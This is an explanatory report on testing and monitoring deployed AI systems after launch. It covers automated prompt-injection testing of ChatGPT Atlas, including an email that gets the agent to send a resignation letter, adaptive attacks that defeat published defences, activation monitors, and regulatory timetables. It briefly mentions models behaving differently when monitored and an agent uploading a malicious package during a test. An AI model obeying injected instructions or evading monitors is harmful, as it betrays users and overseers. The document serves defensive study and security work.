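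An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic concluded that all of them were requests its policy allows. Outside testers using a stricter policy could have reported a different number of breaks from the same transcripts.

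### Does a test result carry over to a point release?

Franco concludes that operators shouldn't rely on the previous version's test results after a small upgrade, such as the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. This advice is sound even if the new attacker caused the whole increase. Either Fable 5.1 is easier to attack than Fable 5, or attackers improved within a few months and Fable 5's score is out of date. In both cases, an operator who still used the earlier 2.72% would underestimate the risk.

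Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, and the newer model did better. That makes their comparison more reliable than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The evidence doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is three times as vulnerable as Fable 5. It also covers only one point release, so it doesn't show that point releases usually make models weaker.

An overall score can also hide differences between types of attack that matter to a particular operator. Against Fable 5.1, attacks involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time, while those asking for help to develop software exploits never succeeded. Against Opus 4.8, the exploit attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time. A mental health service and a code-hosting company could reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

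By November, Fable 5.1 had a successor too. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card again covers cybersecurity, safeguards and agent safety. AI4I's published comparison stops at Fable 5.1, so operators who have since upgraded need new results, ideally from a test that runs the same attacker and judges on both versions.

### Monitoring a model's activations

The linear probe in Anthropic's production system is a simple activation monitor. Reflection AI, an American AI developer, has built a more complex one to detect people using its Beam model for cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network with about 350,000 parameters that updates its score at every token. Unlike a probe that scores each token separately, it keeps a running summary of the conversation,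 so the same request can score differently depending on what came before it.

They divided long agent sessions into segments, such as a single request or action, and labelled each as harmful or harmless. They set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the monitor caught 93.1% of the harmful segments. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that judged the text of each segment, caught 72.7% at the same calibration target.

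The activation monitor had some advantages in this comparison. It had trained on about a million segments labelled by the same automated process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per segment. A text classifier trained for the job, like Anthropic's, might do better. At the threshold used, the monitor also wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, about a hundred times the 0.05% that Anthropic's system flagged on live traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Reflection AI chose difficult examples and counted whole sessions, half of them longer than 19,000 tokens.

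Ordinary programming work better shows how often the monitor would interrupt people. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Another text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 0.09%, and Alfano and colleagues get 0.12% with a slightly more cautious formula. The text monitors judged whole sessions here instead of scoring every token, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. For an operator with mostly harmless traffic, the difference in false alarms could matter more than the difference in detection.

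The activation monitor's main advantage is that it can run continuously with little overhead. On a dedicated extra processor, it reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 people using the service at once. When it shared a processor with the model, it reduced output by 4.8%.

Reflection AI also replayed attacks that had already worked on Beam. The monitor would have reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the answer from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 harmful goals, the number attackers could achieve unflagged fell from 77 to 16. The replayed attacks were not adapted to the monitor, and adaptive ones would probably succeed more often.

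Activation monitors are also tied to a particular model. A text classifier can process a new model's output immediately, although its accuracy may change. A probe is trained on one model's internal numbers, and a new model may represent the same ideas differently. An operator that upgrades its model therefore has to retrain or at least recalibrate the probe, then repeat the attack tests and the trial on live traffic before relying on it again.

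## Continuous automated attack testing of ChatGPT Atlas

Developers can run attack tests continuously instead of waiting for a new model. In December 2025 OpenAI described a system that does this for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in. The browser had launched for Mac computers on 21 October. In its agent mode, the model viewed web pages and clicked and typed as the user would. It could fill a shopping cart or work through an inbox, often in accounts the user was already logged in to.

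From the start, fixed limits prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reading saved passwords, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. Outsiders still demonstrated attacks within days. Fortune (2025) described one in which a web page got the agent to put a malicious link on the user's clipboard, which the user might later paste. The release notes for 28 October list a separate clipboard for agent tasks. They don't mention the demonstration, but the change should have stopped this attack even if the agent followed the page's instructions.

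### An email that resigns for the user

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of prompt injection. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the attacker's email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI's testing software found this attack in a demonstration inbox.

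The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with database injection. A program can send a database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equally complete fix for language models.

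Access logs help less here than in the earlier cases. The Drift thief used a valid token from an unfamiliar address, but Atlas worked in the user's own browser with the user's own logins, so the email provider's log would show the resignation as an ordinary message from the usual machine. David C recommends that operators also log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigate failed calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right.

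### How the testing loop works

OpenAI's automated attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its attacks succeed. It drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the browser agent on the text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

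OpenAI then uses successful attacks to train updated agents to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's task, concentrating on attacks that the current agent fails to resist. By 22 December, after the attacker had found a new class of injection, OpenAI had shipped one of these updated agents to all Atlas users. Some attacks also reveal gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each request, which OpenAI can fix without retraining.

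OpenAI also feeds attacks by real adversaries into the same loop. It looks for signs of attacks across its services, imitates the techniques it finds and tests its defences against them. An attack on one user can therefore lead to a fix for everyone, if OpenAI recognises it.

The internal attacker has one advantage over criminals: it can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. If the resignation email fails, the agent may never have opened it, may have rejected it as suspicious, or may have drafted the letter and then stopped to ask the user. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, but the internal attacker can use the reasoning to decide whether to change the subject line or the argument.

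Users had little way of telling when the defences changed. The agent section of the 18 December release notes lists only a fix for conversation titles, and no entry up to March 2026 refers to prompt injection. A company running its own attack tests on Atlas could not have used the notes to decide when to repeat them.

### Why a list of attacks ages

Most operators can't train their own attacker, so they may replay a saved list of attacks instead. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how well saved attacks carry over between models. The researchers took 62 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and replayed each one three times against all three models. The replays worked in 67% of trials on the model the attack had originally beaten, but only 12% on the other two.

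An operator that switches models could therefore see the attack success rate drop from 67% to 12% without its service becoming any safer. The change also depends on the direction of the switch, since attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

Once developers have trained on a saved list, only new attacks can show whether the model has learned more than the list itself.

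### Twelve defences and attackers that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference new attacks make. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some added protective wording to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered its inputs, and some used a secret check that an injection was likely to disrupt. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

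The researchers attacked each defence with a method that could adapt to it, such as reinforcement learning or a search that kept and varied the most promising attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist injections had a published attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time.

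These attackers had more help than most criminals would get. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and in attacks on filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The results therefore show what a determined attacker can eventually do, but are a poor guide to how often a casual one will succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

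In a competition, more than 500 participants between them found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it pools hundreds of them against one search method. But it also shows that an automated attacker can fail where a successful attack exists, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats its failure as evidence of safety.

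The same study also supports OpenAI's approach in one respect. Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that in earlier work on image classifiers, only training with freshly optimised attacks gave meaningful protection. OpenAI's loop generates such attacks. Any protection is most likely to cover the kinds of attack the automated attacker tries.

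### From the first round to the fifteenth

Jain and colleagues also measured what persistence adds. They built 21 scenarios in which a model had to complete a task, such as reviewing a paper or sorting support tickets, while an attacking model controlled some of the text it read. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded to its earlier attempts. The defender started afresh each time. Each of the three models attacked and defended in turn, for 945 contests in all:

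| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attack success rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. After a single round, all three models would have looked nearly perfect.

A separate experiment on three scenarios provides evidence that the attackers learned from their earlier attempts. Attackers that could see those attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none. The table alone doesn't prove learning, because an attack with a 1% chance of success, repeated 15 times independently, has a 14% chance of working at least once, which is close to Gemini's result.

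The defender's lack of memory also helped the attackers. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. An agent that receives an attacker's emails on different days probably wouldn't remember the earlier ones, so the test without memory is more realistic for an inbox. However, the models in these contests had no working tools, and an attack succeeded by producing a forbidden output rather than completing a real theft, so the percentages can't be read as success rates against Atlas.

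### Google's published figures for Gemini

OpenAI's account of Atlas lacks before-and-after figures, but Google has published some for Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a system at Google DeepMind that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

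Google used attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5, then first tested the new model with a fixed set of 1,799 prompts. These had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The attackers then adapted to the new model:

| Attack method | Task | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that keeps the best attempts | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
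| Same | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes attacks, another criticises them | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Same | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random text added to a plain request | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Same | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the average of the six rates from 89% to 42%. It worked best against random text and worst against fluent language. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, to see whether the protection would extend to a tool left out of training, and it hardly did against the branching search.

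The 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable, because the fixed set covered other tools and each figure in the table is for the best attack found. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had used only the fixed set. They also found that attacks developed without the defence in place did better than attacks adapted to it in 8 of 24 comparisons on Gemini 2.0. Testers should therefore keep replaying old attacks alongside new ones.

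On the calendar task, adding a warning to the prompt helped more than the training did. When Google followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, the branching search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning would also interfere when a user wants to send a passport number to an airline.

These figures date from May 2025 and are for the models without the other safeguards in Google's products. Google's later accounts describe more of the process but give fewer results. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google collects attacks from staff, software, paid outside researchers and public reports in one catalogue. Software generates variations on them, and Google runs the resulting tests on products such as Gmail with each new defence switched on and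 off. This is a sound way to measure what a defence adds, but Google hasn't published the measurements.

Google also continuously tests the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes software that creates malicious websites in a closed test environment and reports the attack success rate to engineers after each change. The tests prioritize attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that could do lasting harm.

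### How much OpenAI's account proves

OpenAI says its loop finds new attacks before criminals use them and can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". The resignation example partly supports this claim, because the automated attacker found a serious attack and OpenAI trained the agent to resist it. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed. But the December post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell whether the new agent resists most injections or only those used to train it.

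Even a large improvement would need careful interpretation if OpenAI measured it with the same attacker. *Climbing the Hill* explains one reason why an automated attacker may go quiet. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) considers a common form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker makes a group of K attempts at a task and learns by comparing those that succeed with those that fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the share of groups that contain both is

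1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K

With groups of eight, the attacker can learn from 57% of them when p is 10%, but from only 0.8% when p is 0.1%. An attacker that starts against a strong agent may therefore hardly improve, and its low success rate will look like evidence that the agent is secure. OpenAI's simulator reduces this problem by giving the attacker more information in each attempt than a pass or a fail.

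A missing attack technique is harder to detect. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a test that omits a technique can overstate a system's resistance, however well the test adapts within the techniques it does use. Different attackers can find some of the attacks that others miss. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.

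Outsiders found an attack that worked on Atlas after OpenAI had described the loop. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser plugins with a web page that convinced the agents they were playing a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six copied a user's login credentials, which were harmless test data, and sent them to the attacker. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Anthropic's attempted fix for its Claude extension failed. OpenAI's response counts in favour of rapid patching, but six months of automated attacks had not removed this vulnerability.

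OpenAI has since built a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that trains alongside a varied group of defending models, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earn theirs for resisting it and completing the user's task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting attacks, they could score perfectly by refusing to read any email.

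GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers had on scenarios from a late-2025 competition, so the human advantage that Nasr and colleagues found may not have lasted long. It also successfully attacked every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, even though OpenAI had trained each main model since GPT-5.2 against weaker versions of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and call it OpenAI's most resistant model to date, but say that the problem "remains far from solved".

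OpenAI had said much the same about Atlas: prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is scale. A scam that fools one employee may fail on the next, but all users of an agent run the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on many others.

### Patching or limiting permissions

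David C argues that operators should assume some injections will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can do. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Since training can't remove the confusion, he recommends ordinary software rules that restrict the agent's actions regardless of what the model decides. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the job.

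In the resignation example, the agent only needed permission to change one setting in the mail account to write the out-of-office reply. With only that permission, it couldn't have sent a letter to anyone. Suppose agents read a million malicious emails and 1% of the attacks succeed. Training that cuts the rate tenfold still leaves 1,000 hijacked agents. If they can only edit automatic replies, they produce 1,000 strange replies instead of 1,000 resignation letters.

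But a browser agent is useful largely because it can do many things on many sites. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that an agent processing someone's text should have only the permissions its user would give that person. Under this rule, an agent reading email from strangers couldn't send email, so it couldn't answer most of an inbox. Patching matters most for the actions an agent must be free to take.

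Asking the user for confirmation is a compromise. Atlas's agent was supposed to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked before sending the resignation. The release notes describe ChatGPT as "trained to ask", and a safeguard that depends on training can fail when the model does. In Chrome, ordinary code checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and requires confirmation before the agent opens one.

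Chrome's design limits the agent more strictly. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the agent can act only on those. Another model checks each proposed action against the user's request without seeing the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Google launched a simpler version that did not yet separately track which sites the agent could only read.

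In 2026, OpenAI also put more weight on limiting the damage from attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, said that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled the manipulation of people, and that filters usually missed the well-developed ones. Its example, an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI used a check called Safe Url to detect when an agent was about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The check either asked the user to approve the exact information or blocked the transfer, and it also covered page visits in Atlas. It would probably not have stopped the resignation, because that attack didn't need to leak anything.

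OpenAI had announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for ChatGPT, on 13 February, along with "Elevated Risk" labels for some features in Atlas and other products (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026). *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June the mode turned off live browsing, agent mode and deep research. Users at the highest risk therefore got protection by giving up the agent.

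Permission limits can also have flaws. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and reached a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. Operators therefore need to include these limits in their attack tests. Such flaws are usually easier to fix permanently than a model's susceptibility to persuasive emails, which is a strong reason to rely first on the limits and use repeated training to reduce how often they are needed.

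Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app. The app's built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files (The Next Web, 2026), and a second browser on OpenAI's servers lets agents work remotely. A prompt injection that relied on a download would have failed in Atlas at launch but could succeed in the app, even if the model is no easier to deceive.

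## What guidance and law ask of operators after launch, and how often

The operators in the earlier cases mostly set their own schedules for watching logs and repeating attack tests. Governments have published plenty of advice on both, and the European Union has passed binding rules, but few of these texts specify a frequency.

### What the security agencies advise

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else. It recommends recording inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting up automatic alerts. Operators usually have to switch on much of this logging themselves.

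The agencies want alerts for gradual changes in the data the system receives and for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which can mean that a program is probing the model. They also advise watching for fraudulent logins, unauthorised changes to the model's settings, and attempts to extract data from the model or collect its answers in bulk. Almost two years later, Anthropic accused three companies of collecting answers this way.

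The agencies recommend testing when certain events occur. They say outside experts should audit a system and try to break into it when it is ready to deploy. The operator should test the model again after any modification, run a full evaluation before switching to a new version, and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. The agencies do not say when the outside experts should repeat their work.

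Many companies fall partly outside this guidance. It is meant mainly for systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud, and it excludes organisations that only use a system someone else has deployed. The shop in the introduction rents its model, so it can't record the model's intermediate states or inspect its settings, but it can still log what its own software sends, receives and does.

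On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that six agencies in the same five countries had issued joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises operators to monitor an agent's reasoning, tool calls, memory and permissions as well as its inputs and outputs. Detectors can use fixed rules or baselines, and should be able to pause an agent as well as alert someone. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.

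The agencies also suggest an alarm that triggers when an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions. This could catch an agent that hides its actions, but it would probably have missed Claude's upload of a malicious package during a test, because Claude had first justified the upload in writing.

One of the guidance's invented examples resembles the shop's assistant. A company's agent sorts support requests and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds another supplier's scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's permissions, and the agent checks its own permissions only when it starts. An intruder who takes over the tool can use the agent to reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. A new tool is therefore a reason to test again, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. In another example, an intruder acts under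 a trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the intrusion takes longer to detect.

The agencies recommend "regular" penetration tests, attack tests and outside reviews, but they don't define "regular". An operator could test once a month or once every two years and claim to follow the advice. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to monitor agents continuously and attack them regularly. The agencies admit that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Until the methods improve, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, but many companies already give their agents more access than this advice allows.

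### NIST leaves the interval open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined timing in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as AI 800-4. The report summarises three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers.

They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the operator checks |
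|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service runs reliably |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results |
| Security | Whether attackers can break or misuse the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely |

Attack tests belong under security, but an operator may first notice an attack in another category. For example, a stolen key can show up as a rise in running costs.

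The only obstacle listed specifically under security is that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. Most other security problems affect several categories. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. They also said it was often unclear what to do about an anomaly after finding it. OpenAI had this problem on 27 June, when staff traced an alarm to its source and let the test continue.

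Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs under operations. For example, the shop's records are split between its own software, the model provider and the order database. Spreading agents over many machines makes this worse, because delays between the machines prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant. Rao and colleagues don't offer a remedy. A practical first step is to give each request a number and attach it to every related log entry, so staff can reconstruct the sequence later even if they can't see it live.

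Workshop participants also said that long agent tasks were especially expensive to monitor and that they had trouble hiring people who could do it. One said suppliers would have no reason to build monitoring until customers wanted it. Another pointed out that outside evaluations are often done only once.

NIST's AI 800-4 report treats how often to monitor as an open question. Participants asked whether to monitor after certain events or on set dates, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Some of the literature also discusses when to stop, such as after an operator withdraws a model or a stronger one replaces it. The report recommends no interval, so an auditor or vendor who cites it as a reason to test every quarter is misreading it.

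### The EU's duties and their moving dates

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its monitoring duties mostly concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Both the companies that supply the systems (providers) and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The organisations must also monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions.

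Six months is also a sensible minimum retention period for security. In the Drift case, a six-month log would have held the intruder's earliest traces when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the stolen tokens. But Article 12 is mainly about recognising risks and significant changes in the system. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so other systems' logs could comply with the law and still omit the network address that would reveal an intruder.

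These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

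Systems already in service before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the logging duty for as long as it made no significant design changes, which gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

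Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. It is unclear when these duties start in practice. Both articles are outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates them from 2 August 2026, but a companion entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes a grace period.

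The later date seems more likely to be correct, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act apart from its bans. The provider of a system on sale today therefore seems to have no duty to report under Article 73. A cautious provider could still prepare as if it did, because the work will be needed by the end of 2027.

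The EU AI Act sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the general rule that providers must report as soon as they establish a likely link between the system and the incident, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* then gives national authorities seven days to act.

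Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that providers must report serious incidents. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a user takes over the provider's obligations if it can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. A company that uses a high-risk system therefore needs an emergency contact at the provider and someone who can write the report.

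The 15 days start when the operator learns of an incident, so the deadline limits delays in reporting but not in detection. It never starts for incidents an operator misses because it doesn't check its logs. The deadline would help most in cases like the Medicare breach, where the victim heard from the developer months later.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by simulating attacks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The duties apply to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to a shop that pays to use their models.

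The Act sets no interval for the attack tests. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, gives more detail. Signatories agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to keep collecting evidence after launch. They also agree to test their security with simulated attacks and to give independent evaluators access. After a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, they are expected to file a first report within five days. The Commission has since published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

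Developers must meet the duties behind the code even though signing it is voluntary. Those that don't sign can show in some other way that they comply. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code doesn't prove that a developer has complied. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

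### Britain, US government contracts and the laboratories

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, which ETSI, a European standards body, then developed into the standard EN 304 223. Operators who claim to follow the UK code must log system and user actions, but the code only recommends that they look for anomalies in those logs. These priorities seem wrong, since METR and Hugging Face both had useful signals that nobody acted on in time.

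The code also asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, but it doesn't set a calendar interval. Following the ETSI standard may help persuade a customer or an insurer, but it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

The most specific timetable applies to cloud companies that sell to the US government. Under the traditional route of FedRAMP, the programme that approves them, a company must scan for known vulnerabilities every month, review its audit logs at least weekly, and have an independent assessment with a penetration test every year. Only companies that want to keep the government's approval have to meet these requirements. They were designed for ordinary software, and a vulnerability scanner won't detect that a model obeys instructions hidden in an email. FedRAMP is developing a newer route, 20x, that relies more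 on automated evidence.

US agencies have their own duties when they use AI. Rao and colleagues cite White House memorandum M-25-21 as the source of the government's continuous monitoring requirements.

AI developers' safety frameworks mainly address dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. Early versions tied new tests to growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. OpenAI's 2023 draft required new tests after a doubling. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements.

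The companies have since moved away from these numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties testing to new deployments and significant changes, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for regular evaluations. Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. A shop couldn't use any of these to decide when to retest its assistant, because the assistant can become easier to attack without the model gaining any new ability.

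The stated intervals and triggers compare as follows:

| Text | Status | Interval or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| NSA-led guidance | Advice | Full evaluation at each new model version |
| Joint guidance on agents | Advice | "Regular" attack tests |
| UK code | Voluntary | New security tests after a major update |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duty from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs kept for at least six months |
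| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Updated model report at least every six months |
| FedRAMP, traditional route | Condition of US government approval | Weekly log review, monthly scans, yearly outside test |

Of these, only FedRAMP sets an interval for reading the logs. Most operators decide for themselves how soon somebody must look at an alarm.

### A calendar for a customer-service agent

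Suppose a retailer with 300 staff and customers in the EU runs an assistant on a rented model. The assistant handles 3,000 conversations a day, looks up orders and can refund up to €50 without approval. An assistant with this purpose is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so the logging rules described above will not apply to it even in 2027.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so customers must know they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security suited to the risk, including regular testing where appropriate. If a breach of personal data is likely to put people at risk, the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible.

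In the calendar below, "judgement" marks a choice that no rule or official guidance makes for the company:

| When | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI system | Required |
| Automatic | Log prompts, replies, tool calls, errors and permission changes | Advised |
| Automatic | Alert staff to unusual spending, bulk reading of orders or a run of refunds | Advised; the limits are judgement |
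| Automatic | Cap spending, and block connections to unapproved addresses | Judgement on the cap; blocking advised |
| Daily, including weekends | Read new alerts and refused tool calls | Judgement |
| Weekly | Read 50 conversations, compare usage with plans and check that all logs are arriving | Judgement |
| Before each model change | Run the full set of attack tests, old and new | Advised |
| Before each change to instructions or tools | Run a shorter set aimed at the change | Judgement |
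| Yearly | Have outsiders attack the whole service | Outside tests advised; the interval is judgement |
| Yearly | Rehearse the response to a stolen key | Regular rehearsals advised; the interval is judgement |
| After a personal data breach | Notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Required |
| After any incident | Replace credentials, search old logs, add the attack to the tests and run them again | Judgement |

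The daily check includes weekends because the intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce account exported data on a Sunday, and the Hugging Face breach began on a Saturday. The check is for weaker signals, such as refused tool calls, and urgent alerts should still reach someone straight away.

Reading 50 of the 21,000 conversations that the assistant handles in a week is enough to find common problems. If 5% of conversations go wrong in the same way, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For a problem in 1% of conversations, the chance is 39% in one week and 87% over four. The sample would almost certainly miss a single successful attack, so the company needs automatic alarms for that.

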